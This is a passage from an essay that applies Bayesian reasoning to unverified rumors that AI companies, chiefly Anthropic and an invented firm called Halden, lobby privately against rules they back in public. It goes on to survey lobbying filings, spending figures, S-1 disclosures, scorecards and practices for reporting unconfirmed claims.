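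All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often Senate aides misreport what lobbyists say, so it helps to vary the inputs and see how far the aide's report should then move a belief.

| Change to the inputs | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 66% |
| h rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | 2.07 | 67% |
| f falls from 0.2 to 0.05 | 2.88 | 74% |
| f rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
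| P(E\|not H) rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.24 | 55% |

A report from a careful aide should move a reader's belief more than one from a talkative aide. Only the ratio of h to f matters in this formula, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the result unchanged. Most aides never talk about their meetings, so h is small, but a report still supports the claim if false stories are even rarer.

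The ratio of h to f also limits how far one report can move a belief. When h is four times f, the report can't multiply the odds of a gap by more than 4, however shocking the remark. Suppose that Halden publicly supports the bill's audit section and the aide says that its lobbyist asked him to delete it. Half the companies with a gap might do this, but only 2 percent of the others. Hearing the request in person would multiply the odds by 25, while the aide's report multiplies them by only 2.4. Specific detail can raise the limit. An aide who half listened may come away with a false impression of hostility, but he is unlikely to invent a request to delete a particular section. If f is 0.02 for a story that precise, the report multiplies the odds by 11.5.

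A reader can give a second-hand report a little weight even though courts often refuse to hear such testimony. Some of the courts' rules protect the accused, whatever the evidence is worth, and the reader isn't deciding a criminal case. In a forum discussion of *hearsay double hearsay and bayesian updates*, a commenter pointed out that the US Constitution gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them, so a court may exclude a statement no matter how reliable it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* notes that judges and juries have to rely partly on principles from outside the law to decide how much admitted evidence should count.

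### When sources agree

Suppose three people each bring the reader a second-hand report with a likelihood ratio of 1.46, and the reports trace back to three different aides in three different meetings. She can multiply the ratios to get 3.1, which raises her belief from 50 to 76 percent. If three websites copy one second-hand report, the ratio stays at 1.46.

In an intermediate case, three people each heard the story directly from the same aide. Their agreement makes it nearly certain that the aide told it, and the combined ratio rises to 1.89. Adding more listeners can't raise it above 1.94, the ratio for the aide's own report, because the aide may have been wrong. Likewise, three aides who sat in one meeting can together establish what the lobbyist said there, but their combined ratio can't exceed 3.5, the ratio if the reader had heard him directly. Even reports from separate meetings aren't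 fully independent if the same blunt lobbyist attended all of them.

How much agreement proves also depends on how specific the claim is. In an example from *From Unreliable Sources*, an analyst asks someone to guess a seven-digit code, and the person guesses without confidence. A second person, who has had no contact with the first, then guesses the same number. The chance of a random match is one in ten million, so the analyst has learned something reliable, even though both people thought they knew nothing. She still has to rule out a shared origin, such as the phone number of a well-known taxi company. "Halden is against regulation" is much less specific, more like a one-digit code, so sources can easily agree on it by accident.

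Philosophers disagree about whether agreement between sources should also make a listener trust them more. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have argued that a listener can infer a source's reliability from how well its testimony fits with other testimony. Erik Olsson rejected this, and *From Unreliable Sources* sides with him, partly because someone spreading disinformation can set up many unreliable sources that back each other up.

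Suppose the reader thinks each of two aides is equally likely to be reliable or to be guessing, and asks both which of the bill's 20 sections Halden wants removed. If they name the same section without having talked to each other, the chance that the first aide is reliable rises from 50 to 91 percent. If the question has only two possible answers, friendly or hostile, agreement raises that chance to only 60 percent. If the second aide simply repeats the first one's answer, the chance stays at 50 percent, because they would agree whether or not either of them knew anything.

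Bovens and Hartmann seem right about independent sources, while the worry about disinformation applies to sources that only look independent. Collins, Hahn and colleagues, in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, also treat the influence between source and message as running both ways. With rumors about lobbying, the reader usually doesn't know whether the sources are independent, so their agreement shouldn't make her trust them much more.

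### Two hundred meetings

The formula for one report works best when the reader picks the aide before she knows what he will say. But many officials meet a company's lobbyists, and the rumor that reaches her comes from the one whose story was shocking enough to spread.

Suppose Halden's private lobbying matches its public statements, and its lobbyists hold 200 meetings in a year. In each meeting, there is a 1 percent chance that the official mistakenly hears hostility to regulation and tells someone. The chance that all 200 meetings pass without a false report is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one false report is about 87 percent.

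If a gap would make at least one such report certain, the existence of a report has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.87, or 1.15, which moves the reader from 50 to 53 percent. Assuming a false-report rate of 1 percent also favors the rumor. At the rate of 0.2 used for a single aide, Halden could expect 40 false reports a year.

The result depends on that error rate. If officials make this mistake in only one meeting in a thousand, a false report appears in 18 percent of years, and hearing a report would be fairly strong evidence. At a 1 percent error rate, Halden would be the subject of two false reports in an average year, and of six or more in fewer than 2 percent of years. Reports from six officials about six different meetings would therefore be hard to explain as mistakes, unless the officials all shared a prejudice about Halden.

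Companies that lobby more will also attract more false reports. If each meeting has a 1 percent chance of producing a false report, a company with 20 meetings a year has only an 18 percent chance of attracting at least one. Anthropic's spending on lobbying Congress has grown quickly, and Mother Jones reports that it has also sent lobbyists to states including Tennessee and North Carolina. If more rumors circulate about Anthropic than about a rival that lobbies less, the reason could simply be that more officials have met Anthropic's staff.

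A person who passes on a rumor can help by saying how many people they asked. "Four of the five officials I asked said this" is much better evidence than "four officials told me this" from someone who has spoken to 60. Somebody also has to ask people whether a company told them in private exactly what it says in public, because they rarely volunteer such a dull story.

### Counting motives twice, and other mistakes

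The starting estimate already includes the company's incentive to say different things to different people, so a reader who raises her estimate because a rumor fits that incentive counts it twice. Suppose she begins at 30 percent, largely because of that incentive. A second-hand report with a likelihood ratio of 1.46 should take her to 38 percent. If she then doubles the odds because Halden "has every incentive", she reaches 56 percent and now believes the claim, though she had no new evidence for the second increase. The source's incentives are separate and belong in f, because the aide is more likely to pass on a false story if he would enjoy embarrassing Halden.

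People also read too much into a company's denial or silence. Nearly every company would deny a vague charge of hypocrisy. If 95 percent of guilty companies and 98 percent of innocent ones would deny it, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.97 and should barely change a reader's belief. Silence is also weak evidence, because many companies routinely refuse to comment on private meetings. Anthropic declined to comment in May 2025 when Albergotti reported that it was lobbying against a federal override of state AI laws, a story that advocates of regulation would have liked. Someone who treats "declined to comment" as a confession when a story is damaging would have to do the same with this one.

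A specific denial deserves more weight. If Halden says it has never asked any congressional office to delete the audit section, a single email could prove it wrong. Perhaps 80 percent of innocent companies would risk saying this and only 30 percent of guilty ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.375 and would lower a reader's belief in the report from 50 to 27 percent. An admission can be even stronger evidence. Once Anthropic had confirmed that it was circulating the leaked draft bill, readers no longer had to judge whether the text was real and could focus on what it meant.

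Another mistake is to use a vague report to support a precise accusation. Mother Jones found that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in a year lobbying for data-center development in California. A Sacramento staffer who heard that lobbying could honestly say that Anthropic argues against regulation in private, but the staffer's report would be no evidence that Anthropic wants weaker rules on catastrophic risk.

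The starting estimates based on tobacco, oil and the two AI texts differ widely between claims, so the estimates after a rumor should differ too. The table applies the same ratios to each starting estimate.

| Claim about a large AI company | Starting estimate | After one second-hand report (1.46) | After three independent ones (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It privately asks for a materially weaker rule on some bill in a year | 50–90% | 59–93% | 76–97% |
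| It does so on a particular major bill | 15–50% | 20–59% | 35–76% |
| It privately tries to defeat a bill that it has endorsed | 2–10% | 3–14% | 6–26% |

Even this gives the last claim too much weight. An official might say "They're antiregulation in private" about any company that asks for amendments, so the remark is hardly more likely if the company is secretly trying to defeat a bill. The likelihood ratio for that claim should be close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 2–10 percent until someone names the bill.

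### A company's word about its own lobbying

Companies also make unverifiable claims about their private lobbying. A policy chief may tell worried employees or journalists that the company privately argues for stronger rules than it can support in public. This could be true, and there are honest reasons to keep it quiet, such as not wanting to provoke the White House.

The calculation is the same as for a damaging rumor, and here h and f are close together. If 90 percent of companies that pushed for stronger rules would say so to a worried employee, and 80 percent of companies that didn't would tell her the same thing, the ratio of h to f is 1.13, and she should move from 50 to 53 percent. Even if she knows the policy chief and reasonably believes he wouldn't lie to her, his honesty doesn't help much if he is repeating what the lobbyists told him.

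Anthropic's response to the leak of its draft bill mixes claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. Anthony Cimino's main defense was that the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. Outsiders can't check that, and a company that was happy with a weak bill would have said the same thing. In the full statement, which thezvi quotes, he also said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the company's published framework would look like as a bill. The offices that received the draft could confirm or deny that. Lawyers can check his claim that the wording "favors state powers" where it is ambiguous by reading the text, without relying on his word.

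Besides the proposals on evaluators, Cimino said that in the coming months Anthropic would explore how government could adjust the pace of AI development across the industry. These promises were weak evidence when he made them, but they will become stronger or weaker evidence depending on whether Anthropic keeps them.

His critics' claims about motive should be discounted in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic "has to know" that the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue later, and that the company seemed to be putting its business interests ahead of safety. He can't see what Anthropic's staff know or what they were weighing, but his criticism of the court procedure holds up without that guess.

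An outsider's flattering report about a company can be better evidence than the company's own assurance. Albergotti identified the bill and what Anthropic wanted members of Congress to do about it, and he described White House staff who were angry about the lobbying. But even a story that makes a company look principled can come from people who dislike it. If some of those staff were his sources, they may have exaggerated how hard Anthropic was fighting them.

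### What the 2026 leak does to the 2024 rumor

Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than its published framework on three points, but this does not prove that the unnamed people who called the company antiregulation in private in 2024 were right.

The leak is evidence about 2024 only to the extent that gaps persist. Suppose a text leaked two years later would show a gap at 60 percent of the companies that had one in 2024 and at 40 percent of those that didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a reader who had reached 59 percent because of the rumor would move to 69 percent. If gaps are very persistent, and the figures are 80 and 20 percent, she would move to 85 percent. If gaps come and go with each bill, the leak shouldn't change her estimate.

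There are good reasons to think 2026 was different. After its clashes with the Trump administration, Anthropic had a new reason to fear strong federal powers. It had also published a detailed framework in June, which gave readers something precise to compare with the draft. In 2024, its public position was already lukewarm, which left less room for a gap between that position and its lobbying. For most readers, a ratio of about 1.5 seems to me a fair guess at the upper limit, though someone who knew that the same people had run Anthropic's lobbying throughout could defend a higher one.

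The leak also counts against the more extreme version of the rumor, that Anthropic was "unequivocally" against regulation. A spokesperson told AFP that the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security program (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Suppose 20 percent of companies that opposed all regulation would circulate such a bill, compared with 50 percent of other companies. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, so a reader who gave the extreme version a 10 percent chance should lower it to about 4 percent.

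Mowshowitz's reading of the draft would change that calculation. His *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that Anthropic was using the last months of a Republican Congress to override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. A company that hated regulation might well offer a mild federal bill to escape stricter state ones. If that raises the 20 percent to about 50, the ratio is 1 and the draft is neutral about the extreme version rather than evidence against it.

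### The Admiralty system

Intelligence services have long graded unverified reports, mostly without Bayes' rule. Britain's naval intelligence staff developed the Admiralty system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if the officer cannot judge it. The information gets a separate number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if the officer cannot judge it.

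An outsider would probably have to grade the 2024 rumor F3, meaning she can't judge the sources and the claim is possibly true. The existence of Anthropic's draft bill would get A1 once the company confirmed it. The system's best feature is that it lets people admit ignorance, which the formula doesn't. It also has people grade the source and the claim separately, since a trustworthy person can pass on an unlikely story.

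Irwin and Mandel criticized the system in 2019, and *From Unreliable Sources* draws heavily on their work. They found the criteria imprecise because "usually reliable" can mean very different things to different analysts. NATO's standards also do not distinguish people who witnessed something from people who only heard about it, and that distinction is most of what a reader needs to know about a lobbying rumor. Most sources reportedly get a B2, a grade that sounds positive without sounding overconfident.

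*From Unreliable Sources* adds that nobody combines the two grades. The number roughly matches the starting probability and the letter roughly matches the reliability of the report, but the system has no step for multiplying them or for asking how likely the report would be if the claim were false. The NATO version bases the letter on a source's record, which an adversary can exploit by supplying a string of true but trivial reports before one damaging lie. A record can also mislead when the source isn't an adversary. An aide may be right every time about when a committee will vote and still be a poor judge of what a company wants.

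People also struggle to use the two grades together. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 nonexperts rate information that carried Admiralty grades. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, analysts who judged an item twice were less consistent when its grades clashed, as in A5, than when they matched, as in A1. The grades for lobbying rumors often clash, for instance when a respected former official tells a surprising story.

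### The objection to invented numbers

The inputs to all these calculations are guesses, so the results aren't measurements, even though "59 percent" looks like a survey result. A critic of Anthropic could choose a low false-report rate and a defender a high one, and each would then have arithmetic to support the opinion they started with.

This is partly right, because nobody should report 59.3 percent from inputs like these, and a single figure without its assumptions is worse than none. But someone who writes that "credible reports suggest" a gap has also guessed how often sources are wrong, and readers can't see those guesses. If a critic states that f is 0.05, a defender can ask why an aide with a stalled bill would be that careful. *From Unreliable Sources* treats such numbers as the betting odds a person would think fair, and points out that a subjective judgment can still have reasons.

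It also helps to run the calculation with inputs from both sides. A skeptic might say that companies with a gap make hostile remarks 50 percent of the time and others 40 percent, with h at 0.6 and f at 0.3. A second-hand report then multiplies the odds of a gap by 1.02. Someone who trusts the sources might say 90 and 10 percent, with h at 0.8 and f at 0.1, which raises the multiplier to 2.8. Starting from even odds, the skeptic ends at 51 percent and the believer at 74. They still disagree, but neither has grounds to call the rumor proof, and they now know they should argue about how often officials get these stories wrong.

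## Which records can confirm or refute a claim about lobbying

A claim that a company says one thing publicly and lobbies for another depends on what the company asked for. The government lobbying records that are easiest to find show only how much a company spent and which subjects it raised. If somebody finds the paper that a lobbyist left behind at a meeting, guesses about how often officials misreport meetings matter much less.

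### Federal filings

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, which Anthony Cimino signed on July 20, lists seven lobbyists and twelve numbered bills. It shows that the lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The report leaves out whether Anthropic supported or opposed any of the bills, because the form doesn't require filers to state a position.

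The filing is even less useful on catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft in June, but the filing doesn't name it. Any lobbying on it would fit under "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", and so would any work that quarter on Anthropic's own draft bill. Dario Amodei isn't one of the seven lobbyists listed, but the law counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their work for the client, so a chief executive can visit a dozen senators without being listed.

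Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly warns that a listed topic doesn't reveal a company's position on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overlooked this when he said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly for tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia's chief executive spent months persuading the Trump administration to loosen them. Adding up the two companies' lobbying spending therefore combines money from opposite sides.

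### How much the companies spend

Steinhauser was speaking to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter. It also found that they had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

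The headline of Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a total of $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings for the quarter add up to $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia used a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two used the definition in the lobbying law. That makes it harder to compare Nvidia with the others, but it can't explain how the same three filings produce two totals.

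POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' separate reports to the company's own figure, which is already supposed to include what the company pays those firms. That would count some money twice. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* may double-count too. It gives $1.1 million for Anthropic's last quarter of 2025, while the company's filing, as listed by Legilist, shows $840,000.

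Anthropic's filings show that it spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and Quartz (2026) reports $1.97 million for the second. Its total for the first three quarters was $5.64 million, compared with $3.13 million in all of 2025. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News) notes that Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter.

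Broader totals are even less informative about any one company. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counted almost $130 million in payments to Washington lobbyists for AI work in 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations to political groups before the midterms and listed OpenAI among the donors. OpenAI says it gave nothing to super PACs or candidates, and a combined total can't show whether that is true.

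### Records that show a side or a request

Other governments and some US states publish more than Congress does.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal filing | Spending, topics, some bill numbers | Side taken, requests, dates of meetings | 20 days after each quarter |
| EU Transparency Register and meeting lists | Yearly spending, laws of interest, meetings with senior officials and members of Parliament | Most contact with junior officials | Meetings within weeks, spending once a year |
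| EU document request | Papers and meeting notes, including requests | Passages that officials withhold | 15 working days in law, often months |
| UK ministerial returns | Who met a minister, and a phrase about the subject | What anyone said | Quarterly, often late |
| California position letters | Side taken, reasons, often exact amendments | Later conversations | Usually before a hearing |
| Declared positions in Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts | Side taken on each bill | The clause in dispute | Days to months |

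Since 2025 the European Commission has required its managers to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists. The minutes should be more informative than a list of names, although the official who writes them can misunderstand the lobbyist. Document requests give access to more records, but they take time. TIME reported on OpenAI's white paper nine months after officials received it.

The British returns might show that Halden, the invented company, met a minister "to discuss AI safety". That entry would be consistent with any account of what Halden asked for. Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants, so Halden's own staff wouldn't appear in it.

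A company's letter to California legislators is the best routine record because it contains what the company asked for in its own words. Committee staff also list a bill's supporters and opponents in their published analyses. A company can stay off both lists by expressing "concerns", as Meta did with SB 1047.

Lobbying reports in Massachusetts could soon show where Microsoft and Meta stand on the state's AI safety bill, on which neither has taken a clear public position. Lobbyists there must report twice a year which bills they worked on and what position they took, and their reports for the second half of 2026 are due on January 15, 2027. If either company lobbied on the bill, its entry should show support, opposition or neutrality, though neutrality would be surprising from a company that had sent lobbyists to several meetings about it.

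Nobody can use the US Freedom of Information Act to get a draft bill that a company emailed to a senator, because the act doesn't cover Congress. It does cover the Commerce Department, so someone might be able to get the same draft if the company sent it there too.

### What a lie costs

A statement deserves more trust when the speaker would face consequences for lying. Lying to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, but the same law mostly covers official paperwork and formal investigations in dealings with Congress. A lobbyist who falsely tells a Senate aide that Halden supports audits has probably committed no crime, though he could be committing one if he told the Commerce Department the same thing. His main risk in the Senate is that the aide will find out and stop believing him.

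Lying under oath is perjury, which also carries up to five years in prison. But prosecutors have to prove that the witness knew the statement was false, which is difficult when the statement is about a belief. The tobacco executives who swore in 1994 that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive never faced perjury charges.

Companies that sell shares to the public face a stricter rule. Investors can sue over a significant false statement in the registration document, or an omission that makes it misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to what the shares cost in the offering. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* reported that it could raise up to $100 billion. The company could therefore owe investors billions for a mistake that would only embarrass a lobbyist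 who made it in a Senate office.

That threat applies only to information investors would care about. A company doesn't have to tell investors which amendments it requested, so its registration document is better evidence of what it believes about risk and cost than of what it lobbies for.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its S-1 registration document. The public version appeared on October 26, ten days after Politico published the company's draft bill. In the public S-1, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

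News stories emphasized the section's length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risk, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length is weak evidence that a company is alarmed, because it can be sued for leaving out a danger but is unlikely to be sued for listing one that never materializes. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, finance professor Jay Ritter similarly noted that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Those 93 pages also cover ordinary problems such as losing key staff.

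Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought it played down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He may be right about the sacrifices. He had understood the filing to mean that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, but five weeks later Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing had little about risks to anyone else. That is mostly a complaint about securities law, which exists to protect investors.

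In the filing, Anthropic gave investors a milder version of its public warning. This is still good evidence against the common suspicion that AI companies frighten legislators while telling investors there is nothing to worry about.

In its S-1, Anthropic warns that an accident at any AI company could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warns that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. These warnings don't by themselves show that Anthropic opposes regulation, because a company can support a rule and still expect it to reduce profits, and investors are entitled to know about that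 expectation.

In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) compared these passages with Anthropic's record on state bills and wrote that the company had publicly opposed SB 1047. That claim leaves out Anthropic's last letter on the bill, which was mildly favorable.

Such documents are more useful for checking claims about cost. Suppose Halden's lobbyist tells a committee that six-monthly audits would force it to close a research lab, but Halden tells investors in its S-1 that it expects audits to have no significant effect on its business. The committee should believe the S-1. This is Coleman's method from the oil industry, and any committee can apply it once an AI company is public.

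Two further records could help test claims about Anthropic. The company had to make its confidential drafts public before it could market the shares, so a researcher can compare what it wrote about regulation in June with what it wrote in October. The Securities and Exchange Commission also publishes its correspondence with a company, but waits at least 20 business days after clearing an offering, so Anthropic's will appear in mid-December at the earliest.

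### Lawsuits and the new Congress

Court discovery, which makes each side in a lawsuit hand over documents, made the tobacco industry's files public. It has revealed much less about AI lobbying. Emails among OpenAI's founders became public through Elon Musk's suit against the company, but the best-known ones are about control of OpenAI and its change from a nonprofit. OpenAI also used that case to seek other people's records. Nathan Calvin of Encode said in 2025 that the company had subpoenaed his private communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.

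The current cases may not help much either. The Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, but Infobae reports that these cover safety incidents and privacy policies. The eight states suing to restrict OpenAI's testing will presumably want its internal assessments of danger. Those assessments could show whether the company's public warnings match its private beliefs without revealing what it asked a legislator to do.

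Democrats have promised extensive oversight when they take control of Congress in January 2027, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested they will issue many subpoenas. Lau and colleagues describe a tracker of these promises, which cover AI companies, data centers, chip exports and the industry's ties to the White House. The plans for AI companies focus on how they disclose safety incidents. An investigation of Nvidia's chip sales may well uncover lobbying records, but they would be about exports. Lau and colleagues describe no promise to investigate what companies asked for on safety bills.

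Congress doesn't need a subpoena to learn a lot about what AI companies lobby for privately. Some congressional offices had Anthropic's draft bill before Politico did, and any of them could have published it.

### Scorecards for AI and for climate

AI Lab Watch, a site created by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, grades AI companies' safety practices and has collected their positions on bills. It is useful for finding old statements, but one person can't follow every state legislature, so a missing entry doesn't mean a company did nothing.

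The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, published a lobbying indicator in July 2025 as part of its safety index. It covers seven companies, but not Microsoft or Amazon, and describes their records on the EU's AI Act, state safety bills and federal preemption. For nine of the 21 entries, the researchers found no public information. Those nine include xAI's entries on the AI Act and federal preemption. This edition also came out before SB 53 passed and before the fights in Illinois and Massachusetts.

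The indicator lists evidence without scoring each entry, so readers can judge it for themselves, but they should check the sources. Most are news stories, and tags in eight of the links show that somebody reached them through ChatGPT. According to the indicator, OpenAI lobbied the EU in 2023 over models like GPT-4. It cites Perrigo's story, but the white paper in that story dates from 2022, before GPT-4 came out. The wrong date puts the lobbying in the same year as Sam Altman's call for licensing, which makes OpenAI look more inconsistent than the documents show.

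The indicator also treats trade associations inconsistently. It describes Meta as opposing New York's RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", but for Google it attributes the opposition to industry groups "with ties to" the company. Two of the groups are the same in both cases, and both companies belong to them.

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, has a more developed method for assessing climate lobbying. Its analysts draw up a grid of policy questions and types of source, such as a company's website, its executives' statements and its submissions to governments. They score each piece of evidence from −2 for opposing climate policy to +2 for supporting it, measured against scientific advice and governments' own proposals, and publish the evidence behind the scores. They score the company's trade associations separately, weight those scores by how closely the company is tied to each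 association, and combine everything into a letter grade.

To find gaps, analysts building an AI version would need to publish the public and private scores side by side, clause by clause and with dates, rather than only an average. If Halden gets +2 for a public letter supporting audits and −2 for a private submission asking to remove them, its average is zero, the same as for a company that has never taken a side. AI also has no benchmark as widely accepted as the UN climate panel's reports, but that matters less here because analysts can measure a company against its own published position. Neither InfluenceMap's method nor an AI version could score an undocumented meeting.

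### Turning a rumor into a claim

Suppose a source says that Halden is "worse in private". When a reporter asks for details, the source says that on September 15, 2026, Halden's head of federal affairs asked House committee staff to delete the section of the FRONTIER Act that requires the largest developers to hire a licensed organization to judge their safety plans. Halden supported that section on its website at the time. The claim could still be false, but the reporter can now check each part of it.

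| Part of the claim | Record that would support it | Record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | An email from Halden's staff or its hired lobbyists | Proof that the speaker was representing another client |
| When | A calendar entry or dated email | An older copy of the website showing that Halden had already changed its position |
| Which provision | A marked-up bill with that section crossed out | A mark-up that changes a different section |
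| What it asked for | The word "delete", or replacement text | Text that keeps the duty and only allows more time |

The marked-up bill is the most valuable record because it could settle the last two rows. Halden's federal filing, due on October 20, is much weaker evidence. It could confirm that Halden lobbied the House on the act, but it would look the same if Halden had spent the quarter defending the section. If the filing mentioned neither the act nor AI legislation, then either the story was wrong or Halden had left something out of a legally required report, an omission that can bring a fine of up to $200,000.

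Halden could answer the story by releasing what it gave the committee. Readers might suspect it released only the flattering pages, so the reporter should ask the committee whether the document is complete. If nobody will produce anything, the claim remains unconfirmed, but it is better than the original rumor because a document found two years later could test it.

### Should companies publish their requests?

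Companies could make much of this checking unnecessary by publishing the bill text, amendments and letters they give to legislators, perhaps within 30 days. They could also list the bills they support and oppose, as lobbyists already must in Massachusetts. Congress could require both by adding a column for these positions to its lobbying form and making companies attach the documents.

Anthropic could have had its critics' advice earlier if it had published its draft bill when it first sent it to lawmakers.

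A reasonable objection to disclosure is that officials need companies to be candid about weaknesses in their systems, and some will be candid only in private, as Farrell and Gibbons's subversion case shows. That is a good reason to exempt technical briefings, but not to keep a proposed change to the law secret.

Bargaining is harder to protect, because a company that publishes its fallback offer can't expect to get anything better. Delaying publication until the committee votes would help, but by then the public would have lost its best chance to object. A thirty-day delay is a compromise that would sometimes be too short to protect the negotiations and too long for the public to object in time.

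Concerns about officials' privacy are easier to address, since a company can publish its text without naming the aide who received it. Publication might also lead companies to make sensitive requests in conversation, which leaves no record. Some requests would still be written down, because a legislator who agrees to change a bill eventually needs the wording in writing.

A voluntary promise to publish lobbying texts would also be unfair to the first company to make it, because critics could criticize its texts but not those its competitors kept private. A legal duty would put every company in the same position, but any company could start publishing sooner.

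### How to report a claim that nobody has confirmed

Until such records exist, writers will have to decide how to handle rumors. "Halden secretly fights safety rules" claims too much, even with "reportedly" added. If the only evidence is one aide's account, a fair version would be: "A House aide who attended a September meeting said Halden asked to delete the section on outside review. Halden denies it, and no document from the meeting has become public." If the aide only heard about the meeting, the writer should say so in the same sentence.

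A claim that doesn't specify a bill, month or request usually needs more questions asked before it is published. A writer who thinks it is important enough to mention anyway should call it a rumor, say what is missing, and not use it to support any other accusation.

The company needs enough detail to answer and enough time to ask the people who attended the meeting. A few working days is reasonable for a meeting held months ago. A company can answer "Do you oppose regulation in private?" with a slogan, so the writer could instead ask, "Between September 1 and 30, did anyone acting for Halden ask a congressional office to remove or weaken this section, and will you release the text you gave them?" If Halden still replies that it has always supported sensible safeguards, the writer should print the question next to the answer.
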